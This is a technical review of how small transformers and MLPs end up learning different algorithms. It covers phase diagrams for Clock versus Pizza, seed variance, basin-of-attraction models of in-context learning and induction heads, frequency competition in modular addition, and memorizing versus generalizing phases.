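The main plots leave out the non-circular networks, which were about two thirds of the one-layer networks and a larger share of the deeper ones. The boundary therefore marks where the two circular algorithms, Pizza and Clock, are equally common, but it doesn't separate a region where most runs are Pizzas from one where most are Clocks. For example, if 34 of 100 runs at a setting on the boundary are circular, then 17 are Pizzas, 17 are Clocks, and 66 are neither.

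The filter moves the line only if it removes different fractions of Pizza-like and Clock-like networks at a given setting. If it removes a larger fraction of the Pizza-like ones, Pizza looks rarer than it is and the line drops to lower attention rates. Zhong and colleagues mention that non-circular networks turn up at low attention rates, which is a reason to check. They also published the one-layer plots without the filter, and describe them as noisier. About nine in ten of the deeper networks fail the circularity test, so a map of Clock and Pizza leaves out most of what those networks learned.

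The effect of the threshold is more predictable. Distance irrelevance tends to rise with $\alpha$, so the fit's threshold of 0.6 puts the line at a higher attention rate than the typical value of 0.4 would. The shift is small if the runs form two well-separated clusters, because few networks then score between 0.4 and 0.6. If many networks are hybrids, the position of the line is partly a matter of convention.

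Each setting on the map has only one seed. Each run has its own random $\alpha$, and in the second set also its own random width, so no two points share the same settings. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs. In the appendices, Zhong and colleagues trained each fixed design without attention many times and plotted a histogram of distance irrelevance, and they made several tries at width 1024. These are the closest the paper comes to repetition, but they aren't part of the map.

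If one point is a Pizza at $\alpha = 0.50$ and its neighbour is a Clock at $\alpha = 0.51$, the difference may come from the seed or from the small change in the attention rate $\alpha$. The seed is the more plausible cause, but only because it would be odd for such a small change to alter the outcome.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later trained many seeds at fixed settings, but only at the two ends of the attention axis. The networks with ordinary attention had a wide range of scores on both measurements, and their distance irrelevance overlapped substantially with that of the networks with constant attention. If the same were true under the 2023 recipe, a threshold on distance irrelevance would label some runs Pizza and others Clock even at $\alpha = 1$, which is far from the boundary for a narrow network. The two recipes differ enough that this remains a guess.

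A network can pass through a Pizza-like stage before reaching Clock, so a map of the same runs made before epoch 20,000 might have had a larger Pizza region.

### What a boundary means when outcomes are random

If the seed can change the outcome, each point on the phase diagram has to be described by the share of seeds that lead to each outcome. With two possible outcomes, the phase boundary is the line where each has a share of one half. With three or more, the boundary between two outcomes is the line where their shares are equal, and both shares may be well under half.

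The line doesn't show how quickly the share changes across it, which strongly affects how much seeds disagree. In the logistic formula, the share goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range of $\alpha$ equal to $4.4/|\beta_1|$. If $\beta_1$ is $-100$, the range is 0.044 and seeds disagree only in a narrow strip. If it is $-10$, the range is 0.44 and seeds disagree over nearly half the map. The boundary could be in the same place in both cases. Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction, but in their results they call the change continuous and take it as a sign that hybrids exist.

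Measuring a share directly takes many runs. Suppose that a fraction $\hat s$ of $n$ seeds end as Pizzas. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of true shares compatible with that count:

$$\frac{\hat s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $z$ is 1.96.

| Pizza networks | Seeds | Compatible shares |
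|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 to 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.81 to 1 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

A single run gives almost no information about the share of runs that learn Pizza at its setting. If sixteen seeds split evenly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, and quadrupling the number of seeds only roughly halves that interval. Estimating a share near one half to within five percentage points takes about 380 seeds. Sixteen seeds are more informative when they all produce the same algorithm, so with a limited budget it makes sense to use few seeds far from the boundary and most of them close to it.

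Logistic regression needs many fewer runs because it treats neighbouring settings as partial repeats of one another. This is why Zhong and colleagues could draw a line from single runs, and random sampling is a sensible design for that purpose. The method assumes that the share of seeds learning a given algorithm follows the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. That assumption would fail in a region where 20 per cent of seeds always learned the other algorithm, however far the settings were from the boundary. The simplest way to look for such a region is to run several seeds at each of a few settings.

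### Phases in physics

The term "phase" comes from physics, where a phase transition means more than a change in which outcome is most common. Physicists describe a phase with an order parameter, a measured number that takes clearly different values on the two sides of a transition. They also expect the transition to be sharper in larger systems. In a small sample, random motion spreads the change over a range of temperatures, and the range shrinks as the number of particles grows. Ice melts at the same temperature in every glass of water because each glass contains so many molecules.

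*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies both requirements to neural networks. A phase transition has to become sharper as width, data or computation grows, so a steep curve is not enough. An order parameter is also most convincing when it differs from the quantity being explained. The 2023 map does well on the second point, since its measurements reveal a difference inside the network that accuracy doesn't, as Zhong and colleagues stressed. The map can't show whether the first requirement is met, because they used a modulus of 59 throughout.

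Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran the size test on a different pair of phases. In grokking, a network memorizes its training pairs and only much later starts to answer unseen pairs correctly. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, took the modulus $p$ as the size of the system, and varied the fraction of all pairs used for training. The main sweep had 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, 10 training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. Their order parameter compares the variation in the network's internal activity along its five leading directions with the variation along all the others.

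The change in this number became steeper as the modulus grew, and settled near the same training fraction. To check that the boundary was shared, they computed a ratio from physics called a Binder cumulant, with averages over the 50 seeds:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

Here $m$ is the order parameter. At a true transition, the curves of $U$ for systems of different sizes should cross at one point. The curves crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. A finer sweep with moduli up to 397 gave 0.418, with less spread between the crossings.

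The variance of $m$ across seeds peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing as the modulus increased. In a crossover, where the change stays gradual at every size, the peak should level off. In the finer sweep, a curve that keeps growing fit the peaks better than one that levels off, by 16.8 on a standard measure of fit, which is a large margin. All 50 seeds at a given setting shared the same training pairs, so the variation across seeds comes from the initial weights and the optimization.

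This is the most careful case for calling a change in a network's behaviour a phase transition, but the evidence is limited. The largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest, the evidence favours a transition over only one particular alternative curve, and the network's width stayed the same as the task grew. Bi and colleagues also could not determine the type of transition. In a first-order transition, such as melting, two phases coexist at the boundary, while in a continuous one, a single state changes gradually into another. The Binder values at the two largest moduli gave some indication of a first-order transition, but the scores of the 50 seeds formed one cluster instead of the two that coexistence would produce.

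The distinction between these types matters for Clock and Pizza because seeds can disagree about the algorithm only if there are two clusters. If half of 64 seeds at a setting on the 2023 boundary score like typical Clocks and half like typical Pizzas, the outcome share is a sensible thing to measure. If all 64 score in between, every seed has learned a similar hybrid, and a share of one half only shows where the threshold lies. Zhong and colleagues report that most circular networks resemble one algorithm or the other, which favours two clusters, but they pooled all settings. A sweep of $\alpha$ with repeated seeds at several moduli would show whether there are two clusters at a single setting, and whether the strip in which seeds disagree narrows as the modulus grows.

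### Maps of other training settings

Phase diagrams of small networks are slightly older than the Clock and Pizza map. In 2022 Ziming Liu, who also worked on that map, and other colleagues mapped how grokking depends on settings such as learning rate and weight decay. Their diagrams had separate regions for networks that generalized promptly, generalized late, only memorized, or learned nothing. In the same year Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic drew a phase diagram of how superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, depends on a feature's importance and rarity.

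Recent maps of modular arithmetic mostly follow the grokking line. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained a network without attention at every point of an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates $\eta$ and weight decays $\lambda$, for 7,560 runs in all. The labels on the grid are grokking, memorization, forgetting and failure to fit. They derived the shape of the boundary before testing it. In their model of training, weight decay always leaves a small error on the training pairs, and this error slowly strengthens the features that the task needs. Each update advances the process by an amount proportional to $\eta\lambda$, so a network that trains for $T$ updates generalizes in time only if its learning rate is above

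$$\eta_* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda T}$$

as long as the weight decay is small. Beyond a critical decay, the features can't grow strong enough at any learning rate. The grid matched the predicted layout, and so did a coarser one for a small transformer. This is a stronger kind of support than the 2023 map has, where the line came from a fit to the runs and the explanation came afterwards.

The grid of Pracher and colleagues has only one run in each cell, and its boundary depends on when training stops. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on versions of addition modulo 97 with the numbers relabelled at random. All 30 memorized and then generalized, but at different times, and about 93 per cent of the variance in timing came from the optimization seed. If they had stopped training partway, the slower seeds would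 have seemed to reach a different outcome. The same could happen to runs near the grid's boundary.

Gu and colleagues also define phases using all the networks that fit a given set of training pairs with the smallest possible weights. A case is "all-good" if every such network generalizes, "no-good" if none does, and "mixed" if some do and some don't. A task's place on their map is the probability of each case over random choices of the training pairs. They prove that for modular addition, the probability of the all-good case approaches 1 as the modulus grows. But the definition concerns ideal solutions, and they note that their results from trained networks are not measurements of these probabilities.

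Other phase diagrams suggest that the 2023 one covers only a small part of the possible training settings. In the learning-rate diagram of *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks grokked the same four arithmetic operations at all six learning rates and never grokked two more complex ones. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) treats weight decay as the variable that controls grokking, but only for ordinary attention. It cites work by Yıldırım in which networks with uniform attention generalized without the usual delay, even with no weight decay. Attention and weight decay therefore seem to interact, which the 2023 diagram can't show because Zhong and colleagues held weight decay at 2.

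These maps show whether and when a network generalizes, but they don't distinguish Clock from Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) checked the algorithm while varying the learning rule, meaning the optimizer and the way training assigns credit to each neuron. On addition modulo 31, every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced Pizza. The learning rule changed the number of neurons that carried out this computation, from about 154 of 256 with a common optimizer to about 254 with equalized credit. This number varied little between seeds. The networks receive the two numbers side by side and have no attention, so the results don't contradict the 2023 map. They show that a large change in the learning rule can change how a network implements an algorithm without changing the algorithm itself.

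The sweep in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) gives every cell of a dataset's grid the same initial weights and random seed, instead of sampling at random. Any difference between two cells then comes from the settings, which makes the boundary less noisy. However, the map describes only one starting point, and the boundary could be elsewhere for another. Averaging such maps over many starting points would show how often each outcome occurs at each setting. Where the maps disagree, the initial weights help decide what the network learns.

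## Basins of attraction in models with few variables

Phase diagrams can differ between starting points because training carries the weights to different places. Even a small transformer can have 200,000 weights, far too many to test a grid of starting points and see where each one leads. Researchers therefore build reduced models, in which a few variables stand in for all the weights, and look for the basins in that smaller space.

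### An attention head described by two numbers

Nguyen and Reddy built such a model for their task with items and labels. They replaced the attention head's matrices with two numbers. The first, $\beta$, sets how strongly the head favours the earlier copy of the item in question. The second, $w$, sets how strongly the labels that the head reads affect the answer, and in which direction. If the items don't resemble one another, the head gives the copy a share of its attention equal to

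$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items in the input, which is 100 in their task. At $\beta = 0$ the copy gets 1 per cent, the same as every other item. At $\beta = 10$ it gets 99.6 per cent. In-context learning therefore needs a large $\beta$ and a large positive $w$.

An MLP separately memorizes labels from the items alone, and the model adds the MLP's logit to the attention head's. Nguyen and Reddy call the model phenomenological. They designed it to reproduce the transformer's behaviour and did not derive it from the transformer's equations.

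The simplest case is one in which exactly half of the labels in every input are $+1$ and half are $-1$. While $w$ and $\beta$ are small, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx L_{\text{mem}} - \frac{c}{N}\,w\,(e^{\beta}-1)$$

$L_{\text{mem}}$ is the loss that the memorizing part would have on its own. The factor $c$ is the average probability that this part still gives to the wrong answer, which starts at one half and falls as it memorizes. Gradient descent then changes the two variables at the rates

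$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}(e^{\beta}-1), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Both rates are zero at the origin, where $w = \beta = 0$, so a run that started exactly there would never move.

### The saddle and its two basins

To see what happens close to the origin, replace $e^{\beta}-1$ with $\beta$ and $we^{\beta}$ with $w$, which is accurate for small values, and measure time in units of $N/c$:

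$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \beta, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = w$$

Each variable pushes the other in the direction of its own sign. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

$$\frac{d(w+\beta)}{dt} = w+\beta, \qquad \frac{d(w-\beta)}{dt} = -(w-\beta)$$

The sum $w+\beta$ grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, and the difference $w-\beta$ shrinks by the same factor. The origin is therefore a saddle point, which attracts runs along one direction and repels them along another. Both variables end up positive if $w+\beta$ starts above zero, and negative if it starts below zero.

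The table follows two runs whose starting values have the same sizes and signs but in different places.

| Time | Run A: $w$ | Run A: $\beta$ | Run B: $w$ | Run B: $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | −0.030 | 0.030 | −0.050 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.012 | −0.012 | −0.042 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.068 | −0.068 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.199 | −0.199 | −0.203 |

In run A the positive $w$ is larger in magnitude than the negative $\beta$ and pulls $\beta$ above zero, while in run B $\beta$ is larger in magnitude and pulls $w$ below zero.

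In the full equations, once both variables are positive they rise for the rest of training, and once both are negative they fall. These two regions are attractors, which are states or sets of states that training moves towards and stays near. The starting points that lead to each attractor are its basin of attraction, and the boundary between the basins is the separatrix. In the simplified equations, the separatrix is the line $w+\beta = 0$.

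The full equations bend this line slightly. Dividing one rate by the other gives $dw/d\beta = (1-e^{-\beta})/w$, and the solution that passes through the origin from one basin's edge to the other is

$$\frac{w^2}{2} = \beta + e^{-\beta} - 1, \quad \text{with } w \text{ and } \beta \text{ of opposite sign}$$

At $\beta = 0.6$ the separatrix is at $w = -0.546$, whereas the straight line gives $-0.6$. The factor $c/N$ cancels in the division, so memorization slows both variables by the same factor. It can stop a run before it makes much progress, but it can't move the run across the separatrix.

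Nguyen and Reddy describe the outcome with both variables negative only as potentially suboptimal, but their formula shows how it works. Suppose that the right answer is $+1$. The input holds 50 labels of each kind, so without the copy there are 49 of $+1$ and 50 of $-1$. A head with negative $\beta$ pays least attention to the copy, so its weighted average of the labels is slightly negative, and multiplying by a negative $w$ gives a logit with the correct sign. This logit can't exceed $|w|/99$ in size, whereas a head that attends almost entirely to the copy produces a logit close to $w$. Both attractors therefore use the context, but only the one that relies on the copy uses it efficiently.

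### Shifting the separatrix

A change to the training recipe can move the separatrix while the starting weights stay the same. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Nguyen and Reddy. Suppose that something in the data gives $w$ a small constant push $b$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \beta + b, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = w$$

The saddle moves to $w = 0$, $\beta = -b$, and the quantity that grows is now $w+\beta+b$. The separatrix becomes the line $w+\beta = -b$. With $b = 0.05$, run B is on the other side of this line because it starts at $w+\beta = -0.02$. After three units of time it has $w = 0.30$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and it is moving toward in-context learning.

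This model also gives an outcome share. Assume that the recipe draws both starting values independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their sum then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and the fraction of starts above the separatrix is

$$P(\text{in-context learning}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The share is 50 per cent at $b = 0$, 76 per cent at $b = \sigma$, 92 per cent at $b = 2\sigma$ and 98 per cent at $b = 3\sigma$. The same push has less effect when the starting values are more spread out, because more of them lie far from the line. The formula assumes that the two variables are all that matters and that memorization never interferes, so it shows how a basin model produces a share and does not predict one for any real network.

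In Nguyen and Reddy's ordinary task, the label of each item is random, so an input rarely has exactly 50 of each. Suppose that an input has 55 labels of $+1$. The network must label one of those 100 items, so the answer is $+1$ with probability 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly and reads the average label with a positive $w$ therefore does slightly better than guessing, even before it can find the copy. This changes the equation for $w$ to

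$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}(e^{\beta} - c_2 w)$$

while the equation for $\beta$ stays the same. The number $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1, and its term stops the head from relying too much on a noisy count. Compared with the balanced case, the equation has gained a push of 1, which is enormous beside starting values far below 1. The saddle has disappeared altogether. Whenever $w$ is zero or negative, its rate of change is positive, so $w$ always becomes positive and stays so. From then on $\beta$ can only rise. Every start leads to in-context learning, unless the network memorizes the labels first and removes the error that drives both variables.

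Nguyen and Reddy tested the effect of balanced labels on the transformer itself. They trained about 20 seeds at each value of $K$, the number of distinct items, and counted a run as successful if it labelled new items with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Far fewer runs succeeded than with random labels, and success required a much larger $K$. At $K = 31{,}336$, well above the ordinary threshold of about 10,000, many runs never learned in context, and some settled at intermediate accuracy.

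These results support the claim that chance imbalance in the labels helps a network start learning in context. They are weaker evidence for the two basins. Nguyen and Reddy did not check whether the starting weights predicted which runs would fail, and the intermediate accuracies suggest more outcomes than the two in the model. The dependence on $K$ doesn't follow from the saddle alone, which would split the starts evenly at every $K$. Speed probably explains part of it. At $\beta = 0.05$, $w$ changes about 20 times more slowly under the balanced equations than under the ordinary ones, which leaves more time for memorization.

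### When a few variables are enough

Nguyen and Reddy assumed that two numbers capture what the attention head learns. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Tiberiu Muşat and three co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, a few variables describe the training of a transformer exactly. Their proof covers tasks in which the network predicts a token from a list of short blocks of tokens, including the standard task for induction heads.

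The proof relies on symmetry. Renaming the tokens consistently, or moving the blocks further apart, produces an equally likely set of training data. A network built only from elementary actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "output the token that the second head retrieved", handles the changed data in the same way as the original, so its loss doesn't change. The average gradient must then have the same symmetry, and the only matrices with that symmetry are combinations of the same elementary actions. A training step adds a multiple of the gradient to the weights, so the new weights are still such a combination.

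An invariant manifold is a set that training never leaves. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, this manifold has 28 dimensions, with 4 in the first layer, 16 in the second and 8 in the output. Only four of the 28 grew appreciably during training, three for the induction head and one for the memorized map. When Muşat and his co-authors removed everything except the three induction directions from a trained network, its in-context accuracy fell only from 77 to 75 per cent.

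An invariant manifold doesn't have to attract runs that start outside it. The separatrix in the two-variable model is invariant, since a run that starts exactly on it stays on it, but runs that start slightly to either side move away. Muşat and his co-authors prove that their manifold is invariant and say that they do not prove it attractive. Their evidence for attraction is experimental. The weights of their two-layer network became more aligned with the manifold during training, and a network forced to stay on the four main directions learned in much the same way as an unconstrained one.

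The theorem also describes the gradient averaged over all possible data. A real batch gives a noisy version of it, which can push the weights off the manifold. If the manifold repelled them, small errors would grow and the reduced description would fail. Several other assumptions simplify the network:

- All token and position embeddings are at right angles to one another.
- The matrices that write each head's output are fixed.
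- The query and key matrices, which together decide where a head attends, count as a single matrix.

Muşat and his co-authors sketch how to relax the last two, without a complete proof.

### Three induction heads in one network

An induction head needs one layer to record the previous token and a later layer to match against that record. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can therefore build one from any two of its layers, which gives three possible circuits. The strength with which layer 2 matches against layer 1's record is $\beta_{12}$, and $\beta_{13}$ and $\beta_{23}$ are defined in the same way.

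| Layers | Records the previous token | Matching strength | Output reads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | layer 1 | $\beta_{12}$ | layer 2 |
| 1 and 3 | layer 1 | $\beta_{13}$ | layer 3 |
| 2 and 3 | layer 2 | $\beta_{23}$ | layer 3 |

Muşat and his co-authors mapped how the initial weights determine which circuit wins. They trained several thousand networks on data in which memorization was useless. For each network, they drew the initial $\beta_{12}$ and $\beta_{23}$ at random between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else, including $\beta_{13}$, to zero. After every training step, they projected the weights back onto the seven directions that make up the three circuits. The winner was the circuit that gave the lowest loss when they kept only that circuit in the trained network.

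Whether a circuit wins seems to depend partly on the initial size of parts it can do without. On the map, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when $\beta_{23}$ was large, which fits the simplest prediction, that a circuit wins if its own parts start out large. But a large $\beta_{12}$ seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use $\beta_{12}$ and whose own matching strength started at zero. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 apparently needed both $\beta_{12}$ and $\beta_{23}$ to be large, although it doesn't use $\beta_{23}$.

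On the map, the region where the circuit in layers 2 and 3 dominates has a sharp boundary with each of the other regions, as a separatrix would produce. The boundary between the regions for the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 1 and 3 is gradual.

The proposed explanation is that some of the circuits cooperate and others compete. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 can grow together because both need layer 1 to record the previous token, and they do their matching in different layers. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs layer 2 for recording, which conflicts with using that layer for matching, and it needs layer 3 to match against a different record. On this account, a large $\beta_{23}$ helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

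Plots of 12 training runs appear to support this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect. Removing layer 2's ability to record the previous token would isolate it, because the circuit in layers 2 and 3 could then never form. If a large $\beta_{23}$ still helped the circuit in layers 1 and 2, the explanation would be wrong.

Cooperation between circuits would also explain the gradual boundary. If two circuits can coexist, a trained network may contain some of each, but the test labels it as only one. Networks that combine the Clock and Pizza algorithms raise the same problem. The gradual boundary could instead come from random differences between batches, or from finely mixed basins. Every run on the map has a different starting point, so we can't tell from the map which explanation is right.

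The map shows a two-dimensional slice of a seven-dimensional space, which is a small part of the space of weights. An ordinary random start would have small values in all seven directions and most of its weight outside them. The constraint may also exclude useful structure. When Muşat and his co-authors trained five-layer transformers without it, on a harder task that requires two successive look-ups, they found directions that belong to no standard induction circuit. In one of these networks, the four expected directions alone gave 59 per cent accuracy, and adding three helper directions raised it to 92 per cent. The constraint ruled out helpers in the three-layer experiment, so it isn't known whether they would change which algorithm the network learns there.

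### Competition between frequencies in modular addition

Networks that learn modular addition also start with many possible solutions and keep only a few. Each number's embedding is random at first, so it contains a little of every frequency. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked which frequencies remain after training. They used a modulus of 59, which gives 29 frequencies, and a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side. They measured each frequency's signal, the squared size of its component in the embeddings. Three to five frequencies usually survived, and the signals of the others decayed to almost zero.

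The number of frequencies that survive depends strongly on the setup. It rose with the modulus and the length of the embeddings, and fell as weight decay increased. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize.

However, the training recipe doesn't favour any frequency. Multiplying all the inputs by the same number turns any frequency into any other, and random starting weights and a random choice of training pairs give none of them an advantage on average. Each frequency must therefore survive in the same share of seeds, about 14 per cent if four survive on average. This symmetry explains the shares without any model of training, but it can't explain why frequency 17 survived in one run and not in another.

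A frequency's starting signal partly explains whether it survives. Ding and colleagues drew 10 sets of embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new MLP weights and a new data split every time. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and the fraction of networks in which it survived was 0.85. They then changed the starting signal of a single frequency and left the rest alone. That frequency survived almost every time when its signal was far above the others and rarely when it was far below them, which shows that the starting signal affects survival.

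A frequency's early growth seems to matter too. Weight decay made all the signals shrink at first, but those of the eventual survivors tended to shrink less. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate survivors from the rest using each frequency's signal and growth at step 4, and it was 83.8 per cent accurate. But with three to five survivors among 29 frequencies, labelling every frequency as dead would be 83 to 90 per cent accurate. They don't report this baseline or whether the classifier's data had equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

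The 50 networks that shared embeddings did not all keep the same frequencies, so the 29 starting signals don't fully determine the outcome. The MLP's weights and the training pairs also affect it. In the two-variable model each start belongs to one basin, but here a start described only by its signals can lead to several outcomes, so a model of the signals can only predict a probability for each outcome.

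### Linear equations and competing species

Ding and colleagues compared the frequencies to species that compete for limited resources, and tried to describe their signals with the kind of equations that ecologists use. The competition version of the Lotka–Volterra equations shows when a start can decide the winner. For two species with equal growth rates and populations $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1(1 - x_1 - a_{12}x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2(1 - x_2 - a_{21}x_1)$$

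Alone, each species grows until its population is 1. The number $a_{12}$ measures how much species 2 holds back species 1, compared with how much species 1 holds back itself, and $a_{21}$ measures the reverse. Suppose that species 1 has reached a population of 1 and a few members of species 2 arrive. Species 2 then grows at the rate $1 - a_{21}$, so it dies out if $a_{21}$ is above 1 and spreads if $a_{21}$ is below 1. The same argument with the species exchanged gives all the cases:

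| | $a_{21} < 1$ | $a_{21} > 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{12} < 1$ | both survive | species 1 always wins |
| $a_{12} > 1$ | species 2 always wins | the start decides |

There are two basins only when each species harms the other more than it harms itself. The separatrix is then a straight line, because the ratio of the populations changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_2}{x_1} = (a_{12}-1)\,x_2 - (a_{21}-1)\,x_1$$

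Species 1 wins if the right-hand side is negative at the start. With $a_{12} = 1.5$ and $a_{21} = 3$, this happens whenever $x_2$ is less than four times $x_1$. In this model too, the species that starts larger can lose. For example, species 1 wins from $x_1 = 0.05$ and $x_2 = 0.15$, although species 2 starts three times as large.

Ding and colleagues first fitted equations that contained products of pairs of signals, as the Lotka–Volterra equations do. With 29 signals, there are 435 such products in each equation. The fit was close, but when they used the equations to compute a whole trajectory, the errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable. They then dropped the products:

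$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j + b_i$$

These linear equations reproduced the signals well over the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps, even when a fitting method set most coefficients to zero. The fit excludes later steps because by then the gradient on the embeddings is negligible and weight decay dominates. Some coefficients were positive and others negative, so some pairs of frequencies seem to help each other while others compete.

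Linear equations can't have two separate stable end states. If all disturbances die away, every start leads to the same resting point. If some disturbance grows, the state can leave in either of two directions, as it does near the saddle, but it never settles. The equations can still fit a run in which some frequencies survive and others die, as long as the coefficients differ from run to run. Ding and colleagues show several different sets of coefficients, which suggests they fitted each run separately. In that case, the fitted coefficients contain the information about which frequencies survive, and the equations describe the path a run took without explaining why another seed took a different one.

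In the competition equations, each species' growth rate is multiplied by its own population, so a species that starts at zero stays at zero. But when Ding and colleagues removed every frequency from the starting embeddings except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, training brought some of the missing frequencies back, and the network finished with four. When they kept the two strongest from the earlier run, the network learned the task with just those two, but with two random frequencies it struggled and ended with at least three. The linear equations allow a signal to grow from zero because they include the constant term $b_i$.

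To explain which frequencies survive, a model would need the same coefficients for all seeds. Ding and colleagues could look for such a model by fitting equations with product terms and a constant term to half of their runs, then using the starting signals to predict which frequencies survive in the other half. The model would probably also need some variables for the MLP, because networks with identical embeddings kept different frequencies.

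## Races between memorizing and generalizing circuits

In the competition equations, one species directly holds back another. Circuits in a network can also compete indirectly, through the loss. Training builds a circuit only while the network still makes errors that the circuit would correct. If another circuit removes those errors first, the gradient shrinks and the slower circuit may never form. In this kind of kinetic competition, the circuit that forms first wins, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

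### Four algorithms for one task

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) mapped such races in transformers trained on Markov chains. They drew $K$ random chains of ten states each, with $K$ between 4 and 2,048, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states. Training sequences almost never repeated, so the network could memorize the chains but not the sequences. The researchers tested it on new sequences from the training chains and on sequences from chains not used in training.

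Four algorithms account for what these networks do, and Gibson and colleagues later traced each one to a circuit. The generalizing algorithms, which they call G1 and G2, predict directly from the network's counts. The memorizing algorithms, M1 and M2, use the counts to recognize the training chain and look it up. Algorithms labelled 1 count single states, and those labelled 2 count pairs of neighbouring states.

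In phase G2, the network predicts that state $j$ will follow state $i$ with probability

$$\frac{m_{ij}+1}{n_i+C}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times that any state has followed $i$, and $C$ is the number of states. The extra 1 and $C$ keep the estimate sensible when there are few counts. In phase M2, the prediction is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \text{sequence})\; T^{(k)}_{ij}$$

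where $T^{(k)}_{ij}$ is chain $k$'s probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $P(k \mid \text{sequence})$ is the probability, by Bayes's rule, that chain $k$ produced the sequence. M1 uses the same sum but works out this probability from the frequencies of single states. G1 ignores the current state and predicts each state about as often as it has appeared.

A small invented example shows how the four differ. There are two states, X and Y, and two training chains. Chain A switches states with probability 0.9 at each step. Chain B moves from X to Y with probability 0.1 and from Y to X with probability 0.3. The sequence so far is X, Y, X, Y, X, Y.

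| Phase | Basis of the prediction | Probability that X comes next |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | counts of states | 0.50 |
| M1 | stored chains, recognized from counts of states | 0.72 |
| G2 | counts of pairs | 0.75 |
| M2 | stored chains, recognized from counts of pairs | 0.90 |

The sequence alternates, as chain A usually does, so six states are enough for M2 to identify the right chain. G2 has only two departures from Y to learn from, so its prediction is still less confident. If the sequence instead came from a new chain that moves from Y to X with probability 0.1, M2 would never give the right answer, because it can only mix 0.9 and 0.3. G2 would approach the right answer as the sequence grew.

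### Telling the phases apart

Gibson and colleagues compared each network's predictions with those of the four ideal algorithms. They averaged the difference over an equal mix of sequences from the training chains and new chains, because memorizing and generalizing networks differ most on new chains. Across $K$ from 8 to 1,024 and up to a million training steps, the network's predictions were nearly always close to those of one of the four algorithms, and each algorithm occupied a connected region of the map. The training loss levelled off near the loss of whichever algorithm the network was using.

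Park and colleagues tested separately whether a network uses pairs of states. They shuffled the input, which keeps each state's frequency but destroys the order of the states. This should hardly change the predictions of a network that counts single states, but should greatly change those of a network that counts pairs.

The attention patterns provide evidence that doesn't depend on the predictions. Gibson and colleagues used two order parameters. The first is the share of first-layer attention that goes to the state just before the current one. It rises sharply when the network enters G2 or M2, since both use pairs of states. The second is the share of second-layer attention that goes to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state. It is large only in G2, where the second layer completes an induction head. In M2 the second layer spreads its attention over the whole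 sequence. In G1 and M1 the first layer spreads its attention widely, so only the predictions can separate those two phases.

M2 has its own circuit, in which the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP layer uses the average to predict the next state. To test whether the average identifies the chain, Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the transition probabilities of the first chain.

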